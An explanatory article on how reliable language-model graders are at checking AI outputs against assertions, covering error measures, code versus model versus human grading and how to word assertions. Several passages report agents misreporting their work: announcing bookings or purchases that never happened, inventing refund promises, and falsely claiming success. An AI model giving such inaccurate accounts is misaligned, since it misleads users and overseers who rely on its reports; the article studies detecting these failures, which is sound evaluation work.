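# How reliable model-based graders are at checking AI outputs against assertions

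## What a model-based grader does and how its reliability is measured

A model-based grader is a language model that reads an output from another AI system and decides whether particular statements about it are true. Each statement, such as "the report gives a figure for every quarter", is called an assertion. Research papers also call assertions criteria, rubric items or expectations. Developers use these graders to measure how often a system does its job when there is too much output for people to check by hand.

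The method's usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). In that study, models compared or scored whole chatbot answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. Evaluators have since moved towards splitting quality into separate criteria, as *Xpertbench* (2026) describes. In the narrowest version of the task, the model gives a yes or no on a single assertion.

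Take an AI agent, meaning a model that works through a task in steps and uses tools such as a file editor. A firm asks it to reconcile a client's ledger for the year and to write the client a short summary. Four assertions describe a good job:

- A1: the file has a row for each of 12 months.
- A2: the summary states the cause of the March discrepancy.
- A3: the agent reran the reconciliation after its last edit.
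- A4: the summary discloses no employee's salary.

A grader judges these assertions from a record, which is everything the evaluator shows it. It can check A1 against the file and A2 against the summary. For A3 it needs the transcript, the log of the agent's actions and of what its tools returned, because only the transcript shows the order of the agent's steps. A4 is a prohibition, an assertion that something is absent, so the grader has to read the whole summary to confirm it.

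What an agent reports can also differ from what it did. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent ends by announcing a booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Records that include a transcript also get long. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set of 2,458 outputs, each with one assertion and a human verdict. The coding transcripts in that set average 49,400 tokens (word fragments).

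A grader can reply with a score, a yes/no answer, a choice between two outputs or a multiple-choice selection (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*). For single assertions, a plain pass or fail is common. Peng and colleagues chose this format because they judged that a graded scale needs extra design and far more subjective calibration.

Anthropic also recommends instructing the model to return "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. Suppose the grader sees only the client summary, which doesn't mention any rerun. The record then shows neither that A3 holds nor that it fails. An evaluator can deal with this missing evidence in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first is to require affirmative evidence for a pass, meaning something in the record that the grader can point to, which still allows "Unknown" for undecided cases. The second is to count missing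 evidence as failure, which settles those cases but doesn't specify how strong the evidence for a pass has to be.

### Code, models and people

Anthropic sorts graders into three kinds.

| Kind | How it decides | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | String matches, unit tests, checks of the final state | Fast, cheap, reproducible | Brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form |
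| Model | Written assertions or rubrics, comparison with a reference | Flexible, copes with free text | Verdicts vary between runs; costs more than code; needs calibration against people |
| Person | Expert review, spot checks | The standard for the other two | Slow and expensive |

A few lines of code could check A1 by counting the rows. A2 would be hard to check with code because the agent might describe the duplicated invoice in many acceptable ways. An accountant could judge all four assertions, but could hardly do so for thousands of runs.

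The accountant's verdicts also serve as the human labels against which evaluators test the other graders. People also disagree with one another. In Peng and colleagues' study, hired annotators and an internal group independently labelled every item and gave the same verdict on 90.4% of them; the researchers then rechecked the rest against the evidence. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), experts judging criteria for financial reports agreed with one another on 81.1% on average. In the measures below, whether an assertion "truly" holds is determined by the final human label, which may still be wrong.

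### Two hundred verdicts

Suppose the agent does the ledger task 50 times, and each run is checked against four assertions. People and a model-based grader each give all 200 verdicts. These numbers are invented.

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 156 | 4 | 160 |
| People fail | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Total | 178 | 22 | 200 |

The 22 in the second row are false passes, where the grader accepted an assertion that does not hold. The 4 in the first row are false fails.

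Peng and colleagues give an example of a false pass, condensed from a real case. A user asked a coding assistant to paste a secret key from a file. The assistant's hidden instructions told it not to reveal secrets and not to mention that rule. The assistant refused the request but cited the rule. The grader was checking the assertion that the assistant avoids quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions, and it passed the response because the assistant had kept the key secret. Peng and colleagues found two main patterns in the errors they read. Sometimes a grader treated partial evidence as showing that an assertion was fully met. At other times it added requirements that were not in the assertion, such as a particular wording, which tends to produce false fails.

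**Accuracy** is the share of verdicts that match the human label, here (156 + 18) / 200 = 87%. That is only 7 percentage points better than a grader that automatically passed every assertion, which would score 80% because 160 of the 200 assertions hold.

The accuracy figure can be split by what people decided. **Pass recall** is the share of true assertions that the grader passes, 156 / 160 = 97.5%. **Fail recall** is the share of false assertions that the grader fails, 18 / 40 = 45%. (Statisticians call these the true positive rate and true negative rate, or sensitivity and specificity.) Accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by how common each case is: 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 45% = 87%. Only a fifth of the assertions are false, so missing 22 of the 40 lowers accuracy by just 11 points. Preventing those false passes may be the firm's whole reason for grading, since one of them could be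 a summary that tells a client what an employee earns.

**Balanced accuracy** is the average of the two recalls, here (97.5% + 45%) / 2 = 71.25%. The grader that passes everything gets 50%, the same as coin tossing. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that evaluators should choose graders by this measure. In one of their examples, they compared two judges on 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. Judge B had higher accuracy (90% to 85%), but Judge A had higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%).

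In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, balanced accuracy picked the judge that best ranked five AI systems 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy. The simulation drew the judges' error rates at random from the whole range between zero and one, so the margin may not hold for real graders.

Balanced accuracy still doesn't show which kind of error a grader makes more often. A grader with 45% pass recall and 97.5% fail recall would also score 71.25%, but it would be useless in a different way because it would reject most good work. Peng and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 were rather permissive when grading coding transcripts, while GPT-5.4 was strict. Evaluators therefore do well to report both recalls alongside any single score.

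**Cohen's kappa** starts from a different worry, that two graders will agree now and then by luck. In the table people pass 80% of assertions and the grader passes 89%. If both gave out verdicts at those rates without looking at the output, they would both pass 0.80 × 0.89 = 71.2% of the time and both fail 0.20 × 0.11 = 2.2% of the time. Chance agreement is then 73.4%, and kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the grader covers:

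kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.87 − 0.734) / (1 − 0.734) ≈ 0.51

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance (*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*). An accuracy of 87% therefore corresponds here to about half of the possible improvement over chance. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured the gap between raw agreement and kappa for 21 models that chose between two answers. On RewardBench, a set of almost 3,000 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 6 to 21 percentage points. The gaps were larger on another benchmark, MT-Bench (34 to 41 points), but those figures are harder to interpret because raw agreement there leaves out the cases that people called a tie.

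Kappa has a flaw of its own. It moves with the mix of labels even when the grader stays the same. Keep pass recall at 97.5% and fail recall at 45%, and change only how many assertions truly hold:

| Assertions that truly hold | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Kappa | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71.25% | 71.25% | 0.43 | 76.25% |
| 80% | 87% | 71.25% | 0.51 | 89% |
| 99% | 97.0% | 71.25% | 0.22 | 97.1% |

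In the last row, accuracy is at its highest and kappa at its lowest. This is called the kappa paradox. When nearly everything passes, chance agreement is so high that actual agreement can exceed it only slightly. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* puts the start of the paradox at about 60% prevalence (the share of cases in one category) for two raters who are equally good at recognising both categories. For the grader here, which recognises one category better than the other, it starts at a little over 80%.

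Collot and colleagues also object to kappa on principle, because it measures agreement between two raters, whereas a grader needs to be correct. This objection would be decisive if human labels were certain to be correct, but they seldom are, and kappa can show whether a model agrees with a human as well as a second human does. In *FinResearchBench II*, for instance, the mean kappa was 0.694 between models and experts and 0.622 between the experts themselves. Such a comparison is fair only when both figures come from the same items, because kappa varies so much with the mix of items.

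What most readers of an evaluation will see is none of these measures. They see the **reported pass rate**, the share of assertions that the grader passed: 178 / 200 = 89%, where the true figure is 80%. Collot and colleagues give the general relation. If a share *x* of assertions truly holds, then

reported pass rate = pass recall × *x* + (1 − fail recall) × (1 − *x*)

which for the ledger table is 0.975 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.89. An evaluator who knows both recalls can run this backwards to estimate the true rate.

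Under this equation, even a lenient grader can report too low a pass rate. This happens in the 99% row, where there are so few real failures that false fails outnumber false passes. The grader also shrinks differences between systems, because it multiplies the true gap in pass rates by pass recall + fail recall − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 0.425 here. If one agent truly passes 10 points more often than another, this grader will show a gap of about 4 points, which sampling error could easily hide in a modest sample. Both results assume that the grader makes errors at the same rates on every system, and Collot and colleagues warn that this assumption fails where a model favours outputs from its own family.

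### Consistency

Consistency is how often the grader gives the same verdict on the same case when the evaluator repeats the grading. Unlike the measures so far, which all compare the grader with people, it needs no human labels, which makes it tempting as a substitute for accuracy.

The grader that passes everything shows why consistency can't substitute for accuracy. It returns the same 200 passes every time it checks the 200 ledger assertions, but it finds none of the 40 failures. Norman and colleagues make the same point about models that choose between two answers, where a model that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a weaker form of this in their study. Both scored above 0.95 on repeat reliability, but they favoured answers in one position, which put their choices 19 and 12.5 percentage points away from an even split.

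*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports a similar result for two small models whose scores for answers were compared with human ratings. LLaMA-3-8B gave identical scores across three runs 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 92.3%, but LLaMA's scores tracked the human ratings less well.

Consistency figures also depend on how many runs must match. *FinResearchBench II* requires identical labels in all three runs. If a grader passes a certain assertion nine times out of ten, two runs will match 82% of the time, but three runs will all match only 73% of the time.

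Consistency is still useful to measure, because disagreement between models points towards hard or unclear assertions. The same benchmark compared a panel of three models with three human experts on 4,052 verdicts. The models split on 616 of these, and the experts also split on 60.2% of those 616.

Consistency checks miss the errors a grader makes every time. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested two strong models on several versions of finance questions, reworded or with the options reordered, and compared their answers with the official ones. About a third of the inconsistent answers were wrong, against about 6% of the consistent ones. But nearly 90% of all answers were consistent, so they accounted for 60% of the errors. The models were answering questions, not grading, so the exact rates may not transfer, but at those rates a team that rechecked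 only its grader's inconsistent verdicts would find 40% of the errors.

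## Choosing code, a model or a person for each assertion

An evaluator has to decide what will check each assertion. Anthropic recommends code where possible, a model where code won't do or the check needs flexibility, and people sparingly, to validate the other two. agent-exam's *Writing judges*, a guide to a tool for testing AI agents, draws a similar line. It reserves code for hard facts about the transcript or the files, and models for anything that needs reading and interpretation. As a procedure, this advice comes down to three questions:

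1. Can someone write a fixed rule that passes every output for which the assertion holds and rejects every other? If so, use code.
2. If not, does the verdict depend on what a passage means? Use a model, and show it the passage.
3. Would competent people disagree about the verdict, or would a wrong verdict cost more than the time needed to review it? A person should then decide, with code or a model as a first filter.

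It is easy to answer yes to the first question too quickly, because a rule can come close to an assertion without matching it.

### The four ledger assertions

A1 (the file has a row for each of 12 months) suits code. The script should read the month in each row and check that all twelve are there, because a script that only counts rows would pass a file that lists March twice and leaves out April. If the task didn't fix a date format, the script also has to accept "Mar", "March" and "03".

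A2 (the summary states the cause of the March discrepancy) needs a model, since no list of phrases will cover every acceptable wording. The evaluator should give the model the true cause, because without it the model can check only whether the summary states a cause, not whether that cause is correct.

A3 (the agent reran the reconciliation after its last edit) calls for both. The order of events is a hard fact, while the result of the rerun needs reading:

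1. Code finds the last action in the transcript that changed the ledger file.
2. Code looks for a later command that runs the reconciliation.
3. If there is no such command, code returns a fail. If there is one, code passes the command and its output to a model.
4. The model decides whether the command reconciled the edited file and finished, or stopped with an error.

This saves the model from searching a long transcript for the order of two events. The fail in step 3 is reliable only if the transcript is complete. If part of it is missing, finding no later run doesn't show whether A3 is true, but the code will still return a fail unless it is written to return "Unknown" in that case.

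Anthropic warns against checking that an agent called particular tools in a particular order, because agents often find valid routes that the evaluator didn't expect. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) found this problem in simulated refund requests. A rule that enforced the order of tools caught all 50 runs in which the agent had called the wrong tool. But it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a model-driven agent that the study's main set of rules had passed. The check for A3 is looser, since it accepts any route that ends with a rerun after the last edit.

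A4 (the summary discloses no employee's salary) most needs a person to check it. Code can search the summary for every name and salary on the payroll. It would miss "the new clerk costs us two thousand a month" if the payroll lists annual pay, and it would flag an invoice amount that happened to equal somebody's salary. A model can deal with both cases, but a leak is serious enough that a person should read every summary that either grader flags, and a sample of those that both pass.

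Someone who reviews a model grader's warnings will probably see false alarms, especially when faults are rare. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested six models as judges of agents that work in health records. If 1% of runs contained a fault, 25% of the best judge's warnings would be real; if 5% did, 63% would be. A person can clear a false alarm in a minute or two, but nobody will look at a false pass unless the firm also reviews a sample of passes.

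### How code gets it wrong

Code gives the same verdict every time on the same input, so if its rule is wrong it repeats the error every time.

Programs that compare an answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting good answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three such programs on mathematics. GPT-4o labelled which answers were correct, and it agreed closely with people on a sample of 1,000 (kappa 0.93). About 99% or more of the answers each program passed were correct. But the programs passed only 78% to 88% of the correct answers on the hardest of four question sets, and only 35% to 58% on a broader set that included physics and finance. For instance, they rejected "45°" where the reference was π/4. *TinyV* (2025) attributes most of these wrong rejections to differences in language, formatting and notation, with language the largest source.

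Huang and colleagues also found that pass recall fell as the answering models got stronger, because stronger models solved questions whose answers were more complicated. A rule that looks accurate on the current system may therefore score the next one too low.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published research results. A researcher then found that the grading rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that nobody could reproduce some of the results exactly. After Anthropic fixed these faults and gave the agent a less restrictive set-up, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the 53-point rise came from fixing the grading.

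Unit tests, which run a program and check its behaviour, can be just as strict. SWE-bench Verified uses them to grade solutions to 500 software problems taken from real projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them.

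In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix didn't need. In one, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, although that name doesn't appear in the problem description. A working fix that calls the function anything else fails before the tests start. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a code change that fixed three.

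The 59.4% covers only the problems OpenAI picked because a strong model kept failing them, and these are more likely to have broken tests. The flawed problems it found make up about 16% of the full 500. Still, these problems matter most when the best models have similar scores near the top.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, while software engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an initial filter had flagged, so they would have missed any broken tasks among the other 445. OpenAI also has a stake in the result, since these benchmarks score its models.

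Some faults in SWE-bench Pro lowered scores, but others let incomplete fixes pass because the tests covered too little of the requested feature. Insufficient coverage was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to engineers, and in 4.1% according to the automated review.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of automatic checkers and found that unit tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the original tests passed 15.3% of the samples that a longer test suite rejected, but on inspection only about half of such samples were actually wrong. The survey also cites a maths checker that accepts an answer off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more.

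Code checks can also be wrong when a language model writes them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, models wrote extra tests to repair weak test suites, and 61.9% of the time the new tests were defective and rejected the known correct fix.

### Code and models on the same outputs

Code and model graders both make errors, so it is useful to compare their verdicts on the same outputs. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) did this for agents that carry out tasks in a web browser. Experts labelled 1,302 runs as successful or not, and the researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of the benchmarks' own rules and of 12 model judges.

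The rules passed 55.9% of the successful runs, and 83.8% of the runs they passed were successful. The model judge that did best on the second measure, a version of GPT-4o, passed 83.1% of the successful runs, and 69.8% of the runs it passed were successful. For every 100 successful runs, the rules wrongly rejected 44 and also wrongly passed about 11 failed runs, while GPT-4o wrongly rejected 17 and wrongly passed about 36 failed runs. The two methods therefore made almost the same number of errors, but most of the rules' errors were false fails and most of GPT-4o's were false passes.

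These errors change the reported success rates. On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks in the study, the rates were:

| Agent | Experts | Rules | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The rules score every agent too low, by 24 points for Claude but only 4 for Qwen. The judge scores every agent too high, by 19 points for Qwen but only 5 for Llama. Both methods rank Qwen above GPT-4o, while the experts rank GPT-4o higher. An evaluator couldn't correct these errors by applying one pair of recalls to all four agents.

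The individual errors are typical of each method. When a task asked for the national park closest to Maine's largest city, an agent named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, and the rule rejected the answer because it accepted only the name. The judge's errors often came from accepting what the agent said. In a task to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box, the agent found the product but never bought it, yet the judge wrote that the agent had "identified and purchased" the cereal.

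GPT-4o is an old model, and a better judge can come closer to the experts. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) tested a judge called WebJudge on the same runs. When WebJudge also ran on GPT-4o, the success rates it reported were 5.9 points away from the experts' on average, compared with 9.8 for the rules. On o4-mini, it was about as precise as the rules, but it rejected so many good runs that its success rates were further from the experts'.

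Model graders can be far too strict. In *PROBE* (2026), two authors checked 208 cases against written policies for tool-using agents and disagreed about only one. On the other 207, they found violations in 20%, while a model judge found them in 77%. The judge wrongly failed 121 cases, nearly three quarters of those that complied, and wrongly passed 4. Even when people agree on how a standard applies, a model may not apply it correctly.

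A model can also make more errors of both kinds than code does. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compares the two on 500 maths problems. The rule-based checker made 52 false fails and no false passes. The model made 81 false fails and 168 false passes, so it was wrong on about half the problems. When a question has a short, exact answer, a model's ability to interpret meaning is of little use, and it has many chances to pass answers that should fail.

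Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker is too strict or too lenient depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it is code or a model. The evidence supports this. A string match on an answer tends to be too strict and a thin test suite too lenient, though both are code. The model judges in *PROBE* and *AgentRewardBench* also err in opposite directions.

Code can check some assertions that seem to need a model or a person, provided it has the right record. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether five models could tell true from false claims of success by agents on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. It reported AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a random false claim a more suspicious score than a random true one. Guessing scores 0.5, and no combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification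 in the prompt. The benchmark compares the final state of a database with the correct one, so code can check the outcome without interpreting the agent's claim.

### Using code and a model together

Code and models often miss different errors. Ghafouri made 416 faulty runs by copying correct runs by clinical agents and putting one error into each copy, such as a wrong dose or a deleted laboratory check. She compared a rule-based checker with a majority vote of the six model judges, which saw the agent's actions, its reasoning and the responses from the health record.

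| Error put into the run | Caught by rules | Caught by the judges' majority |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped laboratory check | 100% | 95% |
| Order reported but never placed | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong clinical code | 0% | 100% |
| Misreported value | 70% | 35% |
| All eight kinds of error | 71% | 87% |

Flagging every run that either the rules or the judges flagged caught 97%. The rules caught no wrong clinical codes, while the judges were weakest on misreported values. Ghafouri read 40 verdicts in which a judge had labeled a run safe. In nine of them, the judge had identified a value that contradicted the health record but still passed the run.

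The benchmark's own grader, which is also code and uses reference answers, caught 91% overall but none of the 38 skipped laboratory checks, because it had no rule for that step.

These figures don't measure how many good runs the code would reject, because Ghafouri only used correct runs that had already passed both code checks. The individual judges flagged between 1% and 14% of these correct runs. A rule that fails a run when either method flags it has the false alarms of both, so evaluators should measure how often each method raises false alarms before adopting the rule.

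The better way to combine code and a model depends on which of the code's verdicts are reliable. A maths checker's passes are nearly always right, so it makes sense to accept them and give the model only the rejections. Huang and colleagues tried this on their hardest maths set. The rules alone passed 87.7% of correct answers, and a model trained to verify answers passed 95.8%. Together they passed 97.6%, and the share of passes that were right dropped only from 98.8% to 98.0%. With Qwen2.5-7B, a general model not trained for this, the gain was smaller, from 87.7% to 90.4%.

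A3 needs the opposite arrangement. If a complete transcript has no rerun after the last edit, the fail is certain and the code's verdict can be final. If a command does follow the last edit, code can determine very little about what it achieved, so the model reviews the provisional pass.

A combination can't catch an error that both methods overlook. Mohammadi added an invented promise to the final reply in 50 refund runs, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. His eight rules didn't cover the reply, so they caught none. A 14-billion-parameter model told to check every step caught nine. The same model caught 86% of all 300 faulty runs, more than the rules' 67%, so its overall rate wouldn't have revealed this weakness.

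### Cost, speed and the look of the errors

| | Cost and speed | Repeatability | How errors look in the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Time to write and maintain the rule, then almost nothing per verdict | Identical while the input and settings stay the same | One task or answer format fails, or passes, every time |
| Model | 10.4 seconds per run for Mohammadi's 14-billion-parameter judge, 30.2 with three votes | Ghafouri's judges repeated 93.4% of their verdicts | Errors spread over many tasks, often where the agent claims success |
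| Person | Slowest; OpenAI used at least six engineers per problem in its first audit | Two experts agreed on 89.3% of the runs that both labelled for Lù and colleagues | Reviewers disagree on borderline cases |

A model grader costs more if it has to find and open files itself. Because each verdict then takes several steps instead of one call, agent-exam uses this kind of judge only for assertions that require reading across files. Evaluators can also only partly control how repeatable a model's verdicts are. They often set its temperature, which controls the randomness of its wording, to zero, but Promptfoo's *LLM Rubric* notes that the GPT-5 series of reasoning models ignores this setting.

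Errors in code are often easier to find once someone looks, because they cluster. Anthropic advises that when a strong model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the cause is more likely a broken task than an incapable model. An assertion that every system passes deserves the same suspicion. If the ledger agent failed A1 in all 50 runs, the firm should open one of the files before blaming the agent, because the script may not recognise "Mar" as a month.

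A lenient model grader's errors are harder to notice. Its false passes raise the pass rate slightly on many assertions at once, and the grader gives a plausible explanation for each one. To find them, someone has to compare the passed outputs with the files or the database, starting with those where the agent's own account is the only evidence of success.

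## Wording the assertion and supplying the record

An evaluator who uses a model as the grader controls the wording of the assertion and the record that comes with it. The wording is good enough if two careful people with the same record would give the same verdict. If they would disagree, the human label for that assertion is close to arbitrary, so nobody can tell whether the grader got it right.

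Peng and colleagues screened for this when they built their test set, RuVerBench. Of its 2,458 pairs of an output and an assertion, 1,615 concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and 843 concern the much longer coding transcripts. The assertions came from four published benchmarks, but the researchers still removed about 6% of them as ambiguous or unverifiable. They rejected matters of taste, assertions that depended on information outside the record, and assertions that combined several independent conditions. A requirement to use the "most up-to-date" information, for instance, has no definite answer unless the task specifies a source or a date. Accuracy figures from RuVerBench therefore apply to screened assertions, and graders will probably be less accurate on a firm's first drafts.

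### Rewriting a vague assertion

Suppose the firm's first version of A2 was "The summary clearly explains any discrepancies and how they were resolved." It takes five changes to make this checkable:

1. The draft contains two conditions, so a summary that gives the cause but not the correction has no obvious verdict. The firm splits it and keeps "The summary clearly explains any discrepancies" as A2.
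2. "Clearly explains" calls for an opinion. "States the cause of any discrepancy" points to something a reader can find or fail to find.
3. "Any discrepancy" leaves the grader to work out how many there were. This ledger had one, so the assertion becomes "The summary states the cause of the March discrepancy."
4. The grader still doesn't know the cause. The firm adds it: "The summary states that the March discrepancy arose because the ledger contained one supplier invoice twice."
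5. The firm adds an example on each side of the line. "A supplier's bill went into the March figures twice" passes. "The March difference came from a data-entry error" fails, because a duplicated invoice is only one of many such errors.

agent-exam also recommends one assertion per condition, because separate verdicts show which part of the output failed. But splitting can go too far. The firm could break A2 into "mentions March", "mentions an invoice" and "mentions a duplicate", and a summary that blamed a missing invoice would then pass two out of three while getting the cause wrong. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how people and models grade law exams, notes that ever smaller items don't always help and argues that their size should follow what the step is meant to test. For A2, the smallest useful unit is the cause.

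### When the condition never arises

A3 (the agent reran the reconciliation after its last edit) assumes the agent made an edit. If the ledger was already correct and the agent left it alone, A3 isn't usefully true or false. A better wording includes the condition: "If the agent changed the ledger file, it reran the reconciliation after its last change." The grader then needs a third verdict, "not applicable", for runs in which the agent didn't change the file.

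A verdict of "not applicable" should count neither for nor against the output. Suppose the firm runs the agent on 50 clients' ledgers. Ten need no changes. The agent edits the other 40 and reruns the reconciliation for 30 of them, so it does what A3 requires in 75% of the cases where A3 applies. Counting the ten untouched ledgers as passes would raise the rate to 80%, and counting them as fails would lower it to 60%. Both figures would also change if the firm took on more clients whose ledgers need no changes, even though the agent hadn't changed.

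Without a third verdict for requirements that don't apply, some graders treat a conditional requirement as if its trigger had occurred. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, when grading coding transcripts, often turned optional or untriggered conditions into requirements. Their prompt may have contributed, since it allowed only "success" or "fail" and didn't specify which to use when a requirement never applied.

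The wording should also specify what counts as the trigger and how to grade the assertion if the trigger occurs more than once. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a method for testing interactive agents, has a rule for each. An assertion counts as covered only if the agent faced the exact situation it describes or a substitute with the same decision point; a similar theme isn't enough. If the situation came up several times, one material failure fails the assertion. Under that rule, an agent that edits the ledgers of two subsidiaries and rechecks only one fails A3.

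Leaving an assertion out of the total isn't always fair either. In an example from Nagl, an exam question worth four points decides whether a second question, worth six, arises. If the second question stays in the total, a student who argues soundly that it doesn't arise can score at most four out of ten. If it is removed, the same student can score four out of four for less work. Nagl lets the examiner decide how to calculate the total. An agent can benefit in the same way. If the ledger needed a correction and the agent never made one, A3 doesn't apply, and the agent avoids an assertion it might have failed. The firm therefore needs a separate assertion that the finished ledger is correct.

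An evaluator needs evidence to mark an assertion "not applicable". A complete transcript with no edits shows that A3 never applied. If part of the transcript is missing, the agent may have edited the file in that part, so the evaluator needs a default rule for missing evidence. Nagl recommends recording "not met", "not applicable", "uncertain" and "check failed" as separate outcomes, so that a later reader can tell why an assertion did not pass. A4 does not need a "not applicable" outcome because its prohibition applies to every summary, and a summary that never mentions staff pay passes.

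### Experiments on wording

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, tested how giving model graders fewer verdicts to choose from affects their agreement with experts. Experts wrote 2,593 assertions for 101 research questions, and three commercial research systems answered each question. The researchers then compared the verdicts of three model graders with those of nine experts using macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each kind of verdict. F1 combines precision (how often the grader is right when it gives that verdict) with recall (how often it gives that verdict when it should).

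Macro F1 was between 0.53 and 0.57 with three grades (satisfied, partially satisfied, not satisfied) and about 20 points higher, between 0.72 and 0.76, with two.

Part of that gain comes simply from having fewer grades. The researchers got the two-grade version by merging "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied". If an expert had chosen "partially satisfied" and the grader "not satisfied", their disagreement now counted as agreement. Merging can't create new disagreements. Guessing would also match the expert more often with two options than with three.

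As Nagl points out, coarser labels raise agreement partly by discarding information. A report that covers three of four required topics gets the same verdict as one that covers none. In *ResearchRubrics*, merging the labels lowered the best system's score from 67.7% to 61.5% and the weakest system's from 56.6% to 48.7%, but did not change the three systems' ranking. An evaluator who wants both simple verdicts and partial credit can write one pass-or-fail assertion for each topic.

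Including short examples in the assertion raised macro F1 by 1 to 4 points, depending on the research system and the number of grades. Having a language model expand and rephrase the experts' assertions lowered macro F1 by 15 to 22 points. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the rewriting changed the assertions' meaning and emphasis. Longer wording is also more likely to introduce unintended requirements.

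A reference answer may matter more than detailed criteria. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested this on twelve questions from Taiwanese national exams. Six model configurations graded the same answers with the full marking scheme, with only the official answer, and with neither. Lin measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the graders. An ICC of 1 means the graders are interchangeable, while 0 means a score depends on the grader and not on what the student wrote.

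| What the graders had | ICC |
|---|---|
| Official answer and detailed criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well made the graders less reliable and raised their scores by 7.4% of full marks. They could still tell good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question they could solve themselves, but on questions they could check only against the official answer, the spread of scores between answers shrank to about a third of what it had been.

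The ICC can fall either because graders disagree more or because the answers all get similar scores. On another set of Lin's questions, the ICC was only 0.466, although the graders disagreed about as much as they did elsewhere. They gave every answer nearly the same score, so ordinary disagreement made up a large share of the variation. Similar scores also caused part of the fall to 0.628.

Lin's study also had no human raters, so it shows that the graders agreed with one another but not that they were right. It did include blank answer sheets, which always scored zero, and sheets with the official answers, which averaged 99% of full marks. These results rule out gross errors but show little about how accurately the graders scored middling answers.

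The criteria mattered more in a comparison that did use human grades. Nagl's survey describes GradeLegal, a study of 87 German law-exam scripts, in which GPT-5 agreed with the human graders better when it had the marking scheme than when it had a sample solution, and best when it had both. The same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement. A sound legal answer may reach a different conclusion from the sample, so a reference answer is a less reliable guide to correctness in law than in geography or chemistry. A2 resembles Lin's questions because the discrepancy has one true cause, and the firm should focus on getting that cause right. A3 has no reference answer, so its wording has to define what counts as an edit and what counts as a rerun.

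### When graders agree on the wrong reading

If a grader's verdicts flip between attempts, agent-exam's advice is to treat the assertion as ambiguous and make it more specific. Han and Kim (2026) tested an automated version of this in *Agreement Without Alignment*. Five models graded a sample of outputs, and an editor model rewrote the 23 clauses on which the five disagreed most, without using human labels.

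After the rewriting, the five graders agreed with each other more on news summaries. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two graders, rose by 0.069. Their agreement with expert ratings didn't change detectably. The rewriting had removed an ambiguity in the news-summary clauses without moving the graders towards the experts' reading. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, the edits had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

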